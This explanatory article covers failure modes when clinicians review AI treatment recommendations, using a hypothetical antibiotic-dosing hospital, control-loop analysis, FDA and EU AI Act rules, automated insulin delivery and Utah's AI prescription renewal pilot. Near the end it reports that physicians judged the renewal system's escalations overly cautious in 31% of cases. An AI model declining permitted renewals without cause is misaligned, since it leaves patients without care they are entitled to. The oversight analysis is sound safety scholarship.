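# Failure modes in clinician-reviewed AI treatment recommendations

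## How a recommended dose is reviewed, given and checked

A clinical decision-support system (CDSS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information, alerts or recommendations. Some of these systems recommend a treatment or a dose, which a clinician approves, changes or rejects before it takes effect. People usually call this arrangement a "human in the loop". It is appealing because the software processes the record and does the calculations, while a trained person is responsible for the decision.

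Patients can still come to harm when a clinician reviews the AI's recommendations, even without a bad program or a careless doctor. A laboratory result may arrive an hour after the dose it should have changed, or an alarm may track a quantity that stays normal while the patient gets worse. Several people and programs may also act on one patient without information about each other's actions. An investigator may later find that the software and equipment worked as designed and that the clinician did what was expected. Specialists disagree about what should keep patients safe in this setting, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what happens to an order between the screen and the patient.

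### Rules, predictions and generated text

*System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), includes alerts, reminders, documentation templates and order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for a condition) under the term CDSS. For safety, it is more useful to divide CDSS by how the software arrives at its output.

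The oldest kind is software that applies fixed rules, each written by a person as a condition and a response. The VA's "weight update" rule, for instance, copies a patient's most recently measured weight into the field that dose calculations use. The same input always gives the same output, and a person with access to the rule can see why.

Developers fit a predictive model to the records of thousands of earlier patients, and the model then estimates a risk or a quantity for a new patient. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, describe such a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system runs inside the electronic health record and alerts staff. Retraining a model, which means refitting it on newer data, can change its behaviour.

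Language-model systems produce text, which is harder to check than a number. An open-ended answer often has no single correct version to compare it with (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes chatbots that talk with patients while licensed clinicians review the transcripts and physicians review any prescriptions. For one of these chatbots, Alan Health's Mo, a physician must rate each reply within 15 minutes.

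Most of the research is about uses other than choosing treatment. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 88 dealt with diagnosis and 26 with treatment decisions. Only four of those 26 measured success by patient outcomes. Claims about how well clinicians and dosing software work together are therefore based on few studies.

### One order through a hypothetical hospital

The hospital, patient and drug below are hypothetical. The numbers only illustrate the mechanism and are not clinical guidance.

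The drug is an invented antibiotic. Patients with healthy kidneys get 10 mg per kilogram of body weight every 12 hours. The level in the blood just before each dose should be between 8 and 15 mg per litre. Below that range the infection survives, and above it the drug begins to damage the kidneys. The level rises in proportion to the dose.

The hospital has a CDSS called the dosing assistant, a predictive model that recommends doses for a prescriber to approve. It uses the patient's weight, the latest laboratory results and the drug record, which lists what the patient has received and when. The most important laboratory result is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work less well.

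At 08:00 the assistant reads a weight of 80 kg, a normal creatinine from a 06:00 blood sample, and a drug record with no conflicting medicines. It recommends 10 mg/kg × 80 kg = 800 mg. The prescriber looks at the dose and the inputs on the screen and approves the dose at 08:10. At 08:30 a pharmacist verifies the order, recalculating the dose from the recorded weight and checking for allergies. A nurse gives the drug at 09:00 and records the time.

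Nothing more happens to the order until 19:00, when the nurse draws blood. At 20:00 the laboratory posts a drug level of 14 mg per litre and a new creatinine result. A monitor, an automatic check separate from the assistant, compares every order with a ceiling of 1,500 mg and every blood level with the 8–15 range. The level of 14 is within range, so the monitor raises no alarm. The assistant reads the new results and recommends the 21:00 dose, and the evening prescriber reviews that recommendation.

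Two other groups support the assistant but never meet the patient. The hospital's informatics team writes the fixed rules, keeps the assistant connected to the laboratory system and handles fault reports. An outside vendor supplies the model and retrains it every six months on recent patient records, including some from this hospital.

### Controllers and what they know

Safety engineers describe such an arrangement as a set of control loops, in which a controller acts on a process, observes the result and acts again. The terms used here come from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards by examining control loops. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. It chooses actions based on its process model, meaning its beliefs about the current state of whatever it controls. Information about the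 results returns along a feedback path and updates the process model.

For the prescriber at 08:10, the process is the patient's infection and the drug in the patient's blood. The process model is what the prescriber believes about the patient, roughly that they weigh 80 kg, have healthy kidneys and take no conflicting medicines. The action is to approve 800 mg. The feedback path starts with a blood sample from the patient's arm, which the laboratory tests, and ends with whoever opens the results in the record at 20:00.

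The prescriber cannot observe the patient's kidney function directly and has to act on a belief about it. If kidney function has declined since 06:00, even a careful prescriber will approve a dose that is too high, because it would be right for the kidney function the prescriber believes the patient has. Software can fail in the same way. Leveson and Thomas recount the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, illustrates the same error with a spacecraft thruster that is commanded to shut down because of a false belief that the spacecraft is on the ground.

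The whole hospital can be laid out in these terms.

| Controller | Action | Process model | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing assistant | Recommends a dose | Weight, creatinine and drug history as the record holds them | New entries in the record |
| Prescriber | Approves, changes or rejects | A picture of the patient from the bedside, the notes and the screen | Results and nurses' reports |
| Pharmacist | Releases or queries the order | The order, the recorded weight, allergies, other drugs | The prescriber's answers to queries |
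| Nurse | Gives, delays or withholds the drug | What is due, and how the patient looks | The patient |
| Monitor | Raises an alarm | Latest drug level and fixed limits | New orders and levels |
| Informatics team | Changes rules and connections | Which rules work | Fault reports and logs |
| Vendor | Retrains the model | How accurate the model is | Batches of records, months old |

The dosing assistant is the controller in one row and the controlled process in two others, because the informatics team and the vendor both act on it.

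### The fast loop and the slow loop

These controllers work at very different speeds. In the fast loop, one patient receives a dose, has their blood level measured, and receives the next dose, all within hours. In the slow loop, staff maintain the software by gathering faults and outcomes from many patients, deciding that something needs changing, and rewriting a rule or retraining the model, which takes months.

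Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In "real-time" oversight, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report for one patient. In "systemic" oversight, a designer watches many cases for drift, a gradual change in how well the model performs, and eventually retrains it. They add a compliance layer in which, for example, a hospital officer uses patient reports to demand retraining. This demand also takes effect through the slow loop.

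One drug level of 14 is enough to decide a patient's dose tonight, but finding out whether the assistant recommends slightly high doses for elderly patients takes hundreds of levels and someone whose job is to review them.

Often, few people are available to maintain the rules. At the VA, Thomas and colleagues found three or four people managing about 4,000 rules, or at least 1,000 each. They learned of broken rules mainly when clinicians filed tickets. Detailed logs were kept for only 30 days, so older faults were hard to diagnose. The account draws on interviews with staff at one very large organisation using one vendor's record system, so the figures may not carry over to other hospitals. But the slow loop, unlike the fast one, has no patient in a bed to keep people's attention on it.

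### When no part is broken

Suppose the assistant recommends 920 mg for the same patient on the third day. It could have arrived at that number in at least two ways.

In one case, the only fault is that the ward's scale is out of calibration and shows 92 kg for a patient who weighs 80 kg. A technician tests the scale with a known weight, sees the error and replaces the scale. A second scale would have exposed the problem sooner.

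In the other case, the scale is accurate. The patient weighs 92 kg after retaining 12 litres of intravenous fluid. As specified, a rule copies the latest weight into the dosing field, and the assistant multiplies it by 10 to get a dose of 920 mg. The prescriber sees a dose that fits the displayed weight, the pharmacist recalculates from the same field and gets the same answer, and the dose is well below the monitor's ceiling of 1,500 mg. But this invented drug does not spread into the extra fluid, so the right dose is still 800 mg. The patient gets 15% too much, and at 20:00 the level comes back at 16.1 mg per litre.

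The second case is an interaction failure, in which harm arises from how the parts work together though no single part has broken. A second or third scale would also have read 92 kg. The pharmacist's review repeats the prescriber's with respect to weight, so the two are not independent checks on it.

The monitor detects the high level and the evening prescriber lowers the next dose, so the fast loop has worked, but eleven hours late. The weight rule is still in place, and the next patient with retained fluid will get the same overdose unless someone files a ticket.

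The VA's actual weight rule causes a milder problem of this kind. According to Thomas and colleagues, hospital wards value the rule because providers there often forget to enter a dosing weight and nurses lack permission to do so. But cancer specialists want the weight to stay locked for the whole course of chemotherapy. When a patient is weighed at a primary care visit, the rule overwrites the locked weight, which makes the treatment plan inaccurate, and staff have to review it again by hand. The report documents extra work and a vulnerability but does not describe an injured patient.

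It is partly fair to call the weight rule a faulty part, since Leveson and Thomas themselves attribute such accidents to flawed system designs, and a flawed design is somebody's mistake. But testing each part against its own specification will find the bad scale and never the bad rule, because the rule meets its specification. That specification was reasonable in its original setting, since on most wards the latest weight is the best one to use. Leveson (2026) makes the general point in *Safety-III* that reliability and safety are different properties, since a treatment can run reliably for years and then become unsafe when conditions change, while remaining just as reliable.

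### The quarrel over "in the loop"

In ordinary usage the prescriber at 08:10 is the human in the loop. Several authors think the phrase misleads, though they disagree about why.

Part of the difficulty with the idea of a "human in the loop" is that it has several origins. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human must authorise the action, and to machine learning, where human responses become training data. A prescriber who clicks "approve" may be checking for errors, authorising the order and creating a record for the vendor's next retraining, all at once. A prescriber who is good at catching errors may still produce poor training data.

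Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that the term "human-in-the-loop" gets the hierarchy backwards. In one of their examples, a physician prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury, and a program suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician may change the prescription, or keep it because the pain is acute. Natarajan and colleagues prefer to call this "AI-in-the-loop" because the physician is in charge and could work without the program. They put treatment planning in the same class, with the physician tailoring a plan from several candidates. The dosing assistant fits this class less neatly because, although the prescriber has the authority, the software offers a single dose before the prescriber decides, and accepting it is the quickest thing to do.

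The harshest criticism of the phrase "human in the loop" comes from Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) in *Humanwashing*. They argue that in a control loop, information comes in from sensors and instructions go back to the machinery. A deployed decision system takes in data from many places and produces a decision, but nobody routinely expects the outcome to be fed back. They conclude that a person who approves the system's outputs is not in a loop, and that the phrase makes the system seem safe without evidence. They accept the term for remotely operated machines and for systems that learn from human corrections, but add that learning loops were never designed to provide oversight.

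Some of this applies to a hospital. Treatment does have a return path, because the drug level comes back at 20:00 and the evening prescriber acts on it. But if the morning prescriber has gone home and never hears that the 920 mg was too much, they have approved an output and learned nothing from it, as Wilson and colleagues describe. Whether a clinician is part of a control loop depends on the rota and on where the record system sends results. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of control while the reviewer lacks, for example, the time, evidence or authority to exercise it.

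From here on, "human in the loop" means only that a clinician reviews each recommendation and approves, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. The term does not imply that the review works or that the clinician ever learns the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this role from a human "on the loop", who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. In the hypothetical hospital, the prescriber is in the loop, whoever answers the monitor's alarms is on the loop, and the informatics team is over the loop.

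### Three views of where safety comes from

Nearly everyone in this dispute would keep clinicians, automatic checks and competent management, but they disagree about which of these safety mainly depends on.

On the first view, safety comes from a qualified clinician who can see why the software recommends a dose and is free to refuse it. US law leans toward this view. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that a 2016 act removed some decision-support functions from the legal definition of a medical device. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one condition is that the software must be meant to let professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

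On the second view, safety comes from automatic checks that cover every case and send people only the few most likely to need human review. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on experience with an AI coaching tool, supports this view by arguing that a clinician with hundreds of conversations to read may miss the ones that matter. Coaching messages are very different from drug doses, but a prescriber with a long queue of approvals has a similar problem.

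The third view, which Leveson defends, is that safety comes from the whole arrangement of controllers, actions and feedback paths, so a better reviewer or alarm will not help much if these parts are connected wrongly.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. The first view depends on clinicians rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice, so it is weaker if they develop automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. It also depends on clinicians getting the relevant information before the patient receives the dose. The second view depends on monitors that measure the right quantity and do not hide a failure by compensating for it. Anyone who hopes to improve the model by retraining has to ask whether they can still find its errors in the records, given that treatment changed what happened to the patients. The third view is most useful if harm often arises from interactions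 between staff and programs that each respond sensibly to the other's work, and much less useful if most harm comes from ordinary broken parts and mistakes.

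## The case for clinician review as the main safeguard

The prescriber in the hypothetical hospital could have refused the 920 mg dose. Twelve litres of retained fluid usually cause visible swelling in the legs and face, which the nurse had probably noticed. A prescriber who had just seen the patient would have had reason to distrust the recorded weight. The dosing assistant had only the number in the weight field, and no other program in the hospital had information that would cast doubt on it.

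The case for relying on clinician review starts with the limits of the patient record, which contains only what somebody measured and entered and may omit the fact that matters. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical child with congenital heart disease who takes several drugs. A clinical decision support system estimates a raised risk of a harmful reaction to one of them and suggests changing it. The change makes sense if an equally good alternative exists. But if the drug is keeping the child stable and the alternatives are dangerous, it may be better to continue it and watch the child closely. The risk estimate can be accurate in both situations, but the right decision depends on how ill the child is, how closely the ward can monitor the child, and what the family wants.

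Clinicians can act on what they know by refusing a recommendation before the patient receives the drug. A rejected overdose does no harm, whereas a blood test reveals an overdose only after the patient has had it. The clinician also answers for the decision. Patients, courts and licensing boards can ask prescribers to explain their decisions, which gives prescribers a motive to have reasons for them. Tambone and colleagues argue that software cannot carry this kind of professional responsibility, however well it performs. They add that a clinician can be personally responsible without being the only one responsible.

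### The arithmetic behind the view

The view depends on a simple model:

harmful orders passed = rate of unsafe advice × rate at which review misses it

Suppose, hypothetically, that a dosing assistant makes 1,000 recommendations a month, 2% of them are unsafe, and prescribers miss 10% of the unsafe ones. Then 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 2 unsafe orders get through each month, compared with 20 without review. To match that result without reviewers, the vendor would have to cut the rate of unsafe recommendations tenfold, to 0.2%.

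The formula is true by definition if the miss rate means the share of unsafe recommendations that prescribers approve, but that share is hard to know. Suppose 15 of the 20 unsafe recommendations contain mistakes a prescriber can see, and the other five result from an incorrect patient's weight that the prescriber and the software both read from the same field. If prescribers miss 10% of the 15 and all of the five, an average of 6.5 harmful orders get through. A hospital that tested its prescribers only on visible mistakes would measure a miss rate of 10%.

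Prescribers may also miss a larger share of unsafe recommendations as the software improves. Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at staying vigilant through long periods of passive watching. If the vendor cuts unsafe advice to 0.5%, or five recommendations in 1,000, and prescribers begin to miss 40% of these because they see them so rarely, two harmful orders still get through, as many as before.

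The formula also leaves out the harm reviewers cause. If prescribers change one in 200 of the 980 sound recommendations into a harmful order, they add about five harmful orders, more than the two they let through. The case for clinician review therefore depends on clinicians both rejecting bad recommendations and leaving sound ones alone, and how often they do both has to be measured.

### What a reviewer needs

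People who defend this view mostly agree on what a low miss rate requires. The reviewer needs information from outside the software's inputs, which for the swollen patient could be a look at the patient, a fluid chart or last week's weight. The reviewer also needs time. A prescriber with 40 recommendations to review in half an hour has 45 seconds for each, and finding and reading the fluid chart might take longer. The reviewer must also be competent, since a prescriber who sees the swelling but does not know that this invented drug stays out of the extra fluid will approve 920 mg anyway.

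Clinicians may have formal authority to refuse an AI recommendation, but in practice that authority depends on whether a junior prescriber can reject one without having to justify the decision to a manager who counts rejections as delays. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward fast acceptance of AI output.

Tambone and colleagues give nearly the same list: knowledge, authority, time, information and independence. They use "independence" to mean that the clinician can weigh the model's output against the clinical evidence and what they know of the patient. The clinician does not have to reconstruct how the model works inside. They recommend that hospitals give clinicians a chance to assess the patient independently and a clear procedure for questioning the software. Their paper is conceptual, and they present the benefit of these measures as a hypothesis to test.

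### How US law builds on the reviewing clinician

In the United States, software that counts as a medical device comes under the FDA, which can require clearance or approval before a company sells it. The 2016 exemption for some CDSS functions, part of the 21st Century Cures Act, covers only functions that meet four criteria, which the FDA interprets in non-binding guidance:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern of repeated measurements. A single glucose result in the record is acceptable, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose sensor is a pattern.
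2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement. A calculator that gives insulin doses to patients fails, because its user is not a professional.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

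The legal requirement of independent review reflects the case for relying on clinicians. Congress was willing to let software go without a regulator's check if a professional could check its advice.

To help clinicians review recommendations independently, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the required inputs and data quality, and explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the software show facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected inputs. For the 920 mg order, a line reading "weight up 12 kg in three days" would have given even a hurried prescriber a reason to stop.

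One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, which its developer trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. Although no urgency is involved, the software remains a device because the developer does not adequately disclose which inputs it uses, what the training and test data consisted of, or which variables drove a recommendation.

The exemption requires that the software make independent review possible, but it does not depend on whether any particular prescriber reads the explanation. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to show that their design allows this review.

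#### A single recommendation

The dosing assistant offers only one dose. According to the law firm Covington, the FDA's 2022 guidance seemed to require a list of options even where only one made clinical sense. In its revision of 6 January 2026, the FDA kept its reading of the statute, under which a specific treatment output fails the criterion about supporting recommendations. But it announced "enforcement discretion", meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria.

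In one of the FDA's examples, software recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. The FDA would not regulate this software. If the software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it would be a device subject to FDA oversight.

Covington points out that the FDA did not explain how developers should decide that only one option is appropriate. In the dosing example, the invented formula gives exactly 800 mg, but a prescriber could probably defend 780 or 820, so it is unclear whether the dosing assistant would qualify.

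#### Time-critical decisions

The current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, replaced the 6 January version. The FDA describes the change as a minor correction that deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions to match the earlier January update. Under the 2022 guidance, time-critical software failed the criterion about supporting recommendations, and critics objected that the statute contains no such limit. Since January, such software has failed the independent-review criterion instead. Covington thinks the FDA's overall approach has stayed the same.

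A clinician facing a critical, urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, because the user cannot adequately consider other information. Software for such decisions is therefore a device, even if it explains its recommendations well.

The FDA gives two examples involving digoxin, a heart drug that is poisonous at high levels. Software that flags low potassium when a clinician prescribes digoxin can be exempt, but software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote for high-risk patients is a device. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis is also a device.

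The FDA has not defined "time-critical", as Covington also notes, and it can be hard to tell whether an ordinary dosing decision qualifies. In the hypothetical hospital, the drug level arrives at 20:00 and the next dose is due at 21:00, but the evening prescriber may have only a minute of that hour for the review. Still, the FDA makes an important concession by not treating a professional's review as a substitute for regulation when the professional has no time to do it.

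### What EU law will require, and when

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, makes human oversight one of several duties for systems it classes as high-risk, whereas US law treats the opportunity for review as one ground for exempting software. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that an AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most AI devices, including decision-support software, need such an assessment.

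Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Tambone and colleagues summarize the article as saying that overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its outputs, and disregard, reverse or interrupt them.

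Article 26 requires the deployer, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), quotes this requirement and also lists duties to follow the instructions for use, ensure representative input data, monitor the system and keep logs. The duty about input data might even apply to the hypothetical weight rule, since the hospital's own informatics team wrote the rule.

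Neither article applies to medical devices yet. Dennstädt and colleagues, writing in June 2026, told hospitals to be ready by August 2026, but that date is now out of date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted on 8 July, sets two dates for the high-risk rules:

- **2 August 2028** for AI in products under the safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, which include the medical device laws. The earlier date was 2 August 2027.
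- **2 December 2027** for the separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The earlier date was 2 August 2026.

A dosing assistant that needs outside assessment as a medical device would come under the 2028 date. Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published a first standard for high-risk systems only in October 2026.

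Even in 2028, the duties will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore use a dosing assistant that a vendor launched in 2027 and left unchanged, with neither duty in force. If the vendor retrains the model every six months, someone would have to decide whether retraining is a significant design change.

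The law may also change again. Under the same regulation, the European Commission can limit some requirements, including Article 14, where device law already gives equivalent protection. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way. According to Taylor Wessing, a reform of the device laws that the Commission proposed in December 2025 would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. Germany's TÜV association, which represents testing and certification bodies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could remove medical devices from the Act. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote on the reform in December.

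### Oversight as a loop

A legal duty to oversee does not specify what the overseer does with a particular order. Gaube and colleagues describe the steps by modelling oversight as a control loop. A person watches the AI system, assesses the risk and decides whether to intervene. After intervening, the person observes the effect. The same loop runs at the real-time, systemic and compliance levels, and people at one level can pass a problem to another.

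In their radiology example, the radiologist notices an error, judges it a risk, decides to override the output and corrects that patient's report. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many cases. A governance committee may then limit the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected uses and report to the vendor. In the dosing example, an evening prescriber would similarly lower the next dose and also tell the informatics team about the weight field.

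The framework is most useful for locating a failure. For monitoring to succeed, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention to succeed, the overseer must be able to act, and a workable action must exist at that moment. For the 920 mg order, the information was available at the bedside, though the dosing screen did not show it, and the dose could still be rejected until the nurse gave the drug at 09:00. If the prescriber was competent to interpret the information and free to reject the dose, the order went through only because the prescriber did not notice the information.

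Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on the framework in four areas, including automated insulin delivery and hiring. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. A prescriber and a pharmacist could easily do the same. These exercises show that the template can reveal gaps in a plan, but they do not measure whether filling those gaps prevents harm.

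### A duty to review and the ability to review

The main objection to relying on clinician review is that a legal duty to review does not make clinicians able to do it. Legislators can require a hospital to appoint a competent overseer, but this does not give the overseer more time on the morning round or put the fluid chart on the screen. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. For example, the prescriber's name is on the 920 mg order, but the prescriber did not write the weight rule and may never have heard of it.

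There is some evidence that hospitals are unprepared. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for their obligations under the AI Act. This doesn't show that clinicians are unable to review a dose, but both complying with the Act and reviewing doses require training. The 2026 amendments softened the Act's duty on staff training. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support "AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

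Defenders of clinician review can accept most of this. Tambone and colleagues write that human presence is not automatically effective oversight, and they oppose assigning responsibility by putting a signature at the end of an automated process. They argue instead that a clinician's duty depends on working conditions. They imagine two clinicians in different organisations who use the same validated system, one with training and support and the other with neither. Reasonable demands on the two may differ. A hospital must therefore give prescribers the means to catch bad doses before holding them responsible for those doses.

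The law already does some of this. Article 26 requires hospitals to provide competent, supported overseers, and the FDA withholds its exemption when the clinician has no time to review. A defender could add that removing the duty would not give prescribers more time, and would take away one of their better arguments for requesting it.

This is a good reply to the charge that clinician review is inherently a sham. But it makes the safeguard depend on staffing, screen design and who is told about overrides, which the prescriber has very little control over. The safeguard also depends on how broadly courts and regulators interpret Article 26, which lists competence, training, authority and support, but not time. Unless "support" includes time, a hospital could comply while giving a well-trained, fully authorised prescriber 45 seconds for each order.

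## The case for relying more on automatic checks and control

If a hospital's prescribers have only 45 seconds for each order, the hospital could hire more prescribers or send them fewer orders. People who want safety to come mainly from automatic checks prefer to send fewer orders. They think software should do more of the checking, and sometimes the treating, because people are poorly suited to approving a long run of mostly correct recommendations.

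Human review becomes harder as volume grows. If the dosing assistant made 1,000 recommendations a day instead of 1,000 a month, reviewing each for three minutes would take prescribers 50 hours a day. Reviewers also sometimes object to sound advice. In Utah, where physicians have been checking an AI system that renews prescriptions, the first physician questioned 9% of the renewals the system recommended. A second physician usually sided with the system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

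Everyday review may also be less thorough than its defenders would like. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which supervises the pilot, notes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that covering clinicians often approve renewals from a queue, with little attention to recent blood tests or vital signs. The office concedes that there is little national data on how closely clinicians review renewals. But it would be much easier for software to match a physician hurrying through a queue than a careful one.

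### Check first, review less, or act alone

The mildest proposal still requires the prescriber's approval but adds an automatic monitor that checks each dose first. In the hypothetical hospital, a rule could hold back any dose when the patient's recorded weight has changed by more than 5% in a week. The swollen patient's weight rose by 15%, so the assistant would have prompted a check for retained fluid before showing anyone the 920 mg dose. This works only if somebody has thought of the rule beforehand.

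Selective review goes further by having software sort the recommendations so that a prescriber sees only the doubtful ones. In the earlier example, 20 of the month's 1,000 recommendations were unsafe. Suppose the software flags 100, including 16 of the 20. A prescriber who had 40 orders to review in half an hour now has four, or seven and a half minutes for each. If prescribers then miss only 5% of the flagged unsafe orders, 0.8 get through, along with the four that were not flagged, for a total of 4.8 unsafe orders.

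Selective review results in fewer bad orders than full review, 5.2 compared with 6.9. Full review lets through only two faulty recommendations, compared with 4.8 under selective review, but reviewers also spoil 4.9 sound ones. Under selective review, they see only 84 sound recommendations and spoil 0.4 of them. The better choice therefore depends on how often prescribers make good doses worse, as well as on how good the sorting program is.

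The boldest proposal is to let software act without approval inside fixed limits and refer anything beyond them to a person. For example, a hospital could let the dosing assistant change a dose by up to 10% from the previous one. The jump from 800 to 920 mg would then need a prescriber's approval. But the assistant could still raise the dose from 800 to 880 mg and then to 968 mg without approval, which would take the drug level from 14 to about 16.9 mg per litre. The hospital would therefore also need to limit the total change from a fixed starting dose.

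### Automated insulin delivery

Automatic treatment within limits is already routine in diabetes. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and must take it for life. Taking too little raises glucose and damages the body over years, while taking too much can make a person lose consciousness within hours.

An automated insulin delivery system has three main parts. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes. An algorithm predicts where glucose is heading, accounting for earlier insulin that is still acting, and adjusts or stops insulin delivery. A pump delivers the insulin through a small tube under the skin. Caps limit how much insulin the pump can give. If the sensor signal drops out, the pump alerts the wearer and typically returns to a preprogrammed background rate. Most systems still need the wearer to enter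 meals, because food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it.

No clinician approves the individual doses. Clinicians choose the settings and look back over weeks of readings, while the wearer answers the alarms.

*A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva et al., 2025) assigned 319 adults who used insulin to either an automated system or their existing method for 13 weeks. The share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 48% to 64% in the automated group and from 51% to 52% in the other group. Both groups wore glucose sensors, so access to glucose readings alone does not explain the difference. The trial was too short to show whether patients avoid long-term complications, and a trial of this size could easily miss a rare, dangerous fault.

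Insulin suits automation because errors show up quickly and each dose is small. A sensor that reads every five minutes produces 144 readings in 12 hours, compared with one blood level for the hypothetical antibiotic. The algorithm cannot remove insulin that the pump has already delivered, but it can stop giving more.

| Treatment | Measurement | Response to a dose | Limit on one error |
|---|---|---|---|
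| Automated insulin delivery | Glucose, about every five minutes | Well understood, though meals, exercise and illness change it | Small doses, caps and automatic suspension |
| Hypothetical antibiotic | One drug level per 12-hour dose | The level follows the dose; the infection responds more slowly | A ceiling of 1,500 mg |
| Renewing a long-term drug | The patient's answers, every 30 to 90 days | Differs from drug to drug | The dose stays the same |

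Many treatments lack these features. An antidepressant takes weeks to work, and no blood test shows whether it has. Chemotherapy doses are large and weeks apart, and doctors may need several rounds to learn whether the tumour is shrinking. An algorithm controlling either treatment would have very little feedback for adjusting the dose.

### Prescription renewal in Utah

Utah is testing automated prescription renewals for long-term drugs. Since January 2026, residents have been able to pay $4 to renew a prescription through an AI service made by Doctronic. The state has waived some of its licensing rules for the pilot. The FDA could object, since software that advises patients directly falls outside the exemption for clinical decision support, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

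The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows an AI system to renew any of about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed it. The system may not start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system checks Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, and hands the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. Pharmacists can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it to a physician.

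Human review decreases in stages. Under the original terms, physicians had to review every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they had to review every decision after the prescription reached the pharmacy. From then on, they would review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later lengthened the first stage, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the office must approve the move to the second stage.

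Monthly sampling can estimate how often the system makes common mistakes, but it is poor at finding rare ones. Suppose the system completes 1,000 renewals a month and two are unsafe. Reviewers who sample 5% of renewals will see an unsafe one about once every ten months.

#### Results so far

According to Fierce Healthcare, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. The company's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations on first reading. The company publicly quotes a higher figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as correct if either of two physicians judged it appropriate. When the system declined to renew and escalated a case on clinical grounds, physicians thought it overly cautious 31% of the time. One of Doctronic's founders said the company could tune the system to approve more.

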